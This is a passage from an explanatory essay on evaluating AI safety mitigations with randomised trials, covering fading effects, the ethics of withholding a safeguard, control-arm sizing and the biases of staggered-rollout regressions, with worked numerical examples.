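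Effects can also fade as people get used to a mitigation. In the Twitter trial, users deleted 11% of the replies that triggered their first prompt, and the proportion fell with each further prompt. But treated users were 4.3% less likely than controls to write a second reply that would trigger the prompt, and 12.9% less likely to write a fifth. The prompts seem to have changed some people's habits even as their immediate effect weakened. A six-week average combines these effects, so the developer should report results by time since each user joined and keep a small control group for longer.

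#### Raising the treated share

If the treated share changes over time, treating each period as a separate stratum accounts for the change. Another problem arises if the developer changes the share by moving existing users between arms, because earlier replies can affect later ones. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports a simulation in which researchers replaced one worrying chatbot reply with a safer one. The chatbot's next reply was also less worrying, and the difference lasted for at least five more exchanges, with no significant fading.

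Leaving every user in their original arm is therefore cleaner. The developer can keep some users out of the trial at first and enrol them later, assigning a larger share of them to treatment.

### Is it fair to withhold a safeguard?

The obvious ethical objection to a trial is that the developer withholds the mitigation from half the people, despite believing it protects them. In the invented example, 300 people who could have been safe go unprotected because of the trial.

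Clinical researchers usually reply that a trial is acceptable as long as experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, a condition they call equipoise. The trials above suggest that this uncertainty is often real. Expert opinion supported Bogotá's leaders when they increased patrols, but total crime may have risen. OpenAI's users liked an update that the company withdrew within days. A new refusal policy could also do harm by turning away people in distress.

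Suppose a mitigation has a 90% chance of cutting harm by a fifth and a 10% chance of raising it by a fifth. Compared with an immediate launch to all 10 million users, a trial with equal arms causes 300 extra harms if the mitigation works and prevents 300 if it backfires, which averages to 240 extra harms. But if the developer launches a harmful mitigation without noticing the problem, the mitigation causes 600 extra harms in every later period of the same length as the trial. A 10% chance of that averages to 60 extra harms per period, so after four periods the trial has, on average, prevented as many harms as it caused. This assumes that the trial would reveal the problem and that nothing else would.

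Uncertainty about whether a mitigation works is a weak justification for withholding it when the developer already has good evidence that it helps and only wants to know by how much. In that case, the developer could compare two versions of the mitigation, so that every user gets one, or withhold it from fewer people. With 10% of users in the control arm, the trial would leave unprotected about 60 people who could have been safe, instead of 300, and would still have about 91% power to detect a reduction of one fifth. However, if misuse can move between accounts, a small control arm receives all the displaced misuse, and the estimated effect can be several times too large.

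The social media trials had different kinds of oversight. Twitter's privacy, policy, legal and research departments reviewed the prompt trial, and staff held an exercise to look for ways it could go wrong. The moderators and MIT's ethics board approved the r/science trial, and Matias explained it to the community afterwards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends ethics approval, informed consent, stopping rules set in advance, and offering the control group access to the intervention when the trial ends.

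Full openness about a trial can conflict with safety. Bogotá's government did not reveal which streets were in the experiment, and a developer has similar reasons not to reveal which accounts lack a safeguard. The developer could still tell users that it runs safety trials and have an independent board review the details.

### Does a staggered rollout solve the problem?

In a staggered rollout, everyone eventually gets the mitigation, in a random order. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. The units randomised can be users or whole segments. For example, a developer could divide its users at random into four equal groups and give the mitigation to one more group each month until all four have it.

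A staggered rollout doesn't necessarily protect more people than a trial with a fixed control group, though it may seem fairer. Over the first three months, it gives the mitigation to an average of 50% of users, the same as a trial that treats half the users for three months and then launches to everyone. The information from each month is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the treated share. The three-month total is 0.625 for the staggered rollout and 0.75 for the fixed-control trial, so the fixed-control trial provides 20% more information for the same number of unprotected users.

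Staggering makes most sense when the developer can't launch everywhere at once, perhaps because it has to translate a warning or train support staff for each country. Some segments must wait anyway, so choosing the order at random adds little work.

#### The extra assumptions

The usual analysis of a staggered rollout is a regression with a baseline for each group, a common change over time and a single effect:

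$$Y_{s,m}=\alpha_s+\beta_m+\tau T_{s,m}+\text{error}.$$

Here *s* is the group, *m* is the month, and *T* is 1 once the group has the mitigation. The model assumes that the groups would have followed the same trend without the mitigation, and that the effect appears at once and stays the same.

A small example shows what happens if the effect takes time to build. Two groups of equal size start at 30 harms per 100,000. The mitigation prevents 6 in its first month and 12 in its second:

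| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the mitigation from month 2 | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| B, with the mitigation from month 3 | 30 | 30 | 24 |

With two groups and three months, the regression estimate is the average of two comparisons:

$$\hat\tau=\tfrac12\big[(A_2-A_1)-(B_2-B_1)\big]+\tfrac12\big[(B_3-B_2)-(A_3-A_2)\big].$$

The first bracket compares A's change in month 2 with B's, which doesn't yet have the mitigation, and gives −6. The second compares B's change in month 3 with A's, and gives zero because A already has the mitigation and is still improving as much as B. The estimate is −3, although the mitigation always prevented at least 6 harms per 100,000 in each group that had it.

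If the effect instead wears off completely after one month, as the effect of a novel warning might, A returns to 30 in month 3. The second bracket is then −12 and the estimate is −9, which is larger in magnitude than the true effect in any month.

Errors also arise when segments follow different trends. Suppose the mitigation does nothing, but a school holiday raises A's rate from 30 to 38 in month 2 only. The regression gives +8, so the mitigation appears harmful. This is unlikely in the user-level design, because a random draw gives both groups a similar share of every segment, so the holiday affects them about equally. In the segment-level design, such errors cancel only on average over all possible draws. When one segment holds 15% of the traffic, its holidays can dominate the result.

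The safest analysis compares groups only within the same month, while one has the mitigation and the other doesn't. In the table, that means comparing 24 with 30 in month 2, which correctly gives −6 for the first month of use. Randomisation justifies this comparison without any assumption about trends. The analysis can't show whether the effect lasts, because every group has the mitigation by month 3. To find out, a developer has to make the last group wait longer for it.

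Later stages of a rollout may also never happen. In Bogotá, Blattman and colleagues randomly selected a second batch of 214 street segments to get municipal services later. Two months after work began on the first batch, they found that the streets in it needed continued work to stay in order, so the city never sent its contractors the second list, and the 214 segments remained in the control group. A developer who justifies a delay by promising everyone the mitigation should first check that it has the resources to keep that promise, and say in advance which results would lead it to cancel the later stages.
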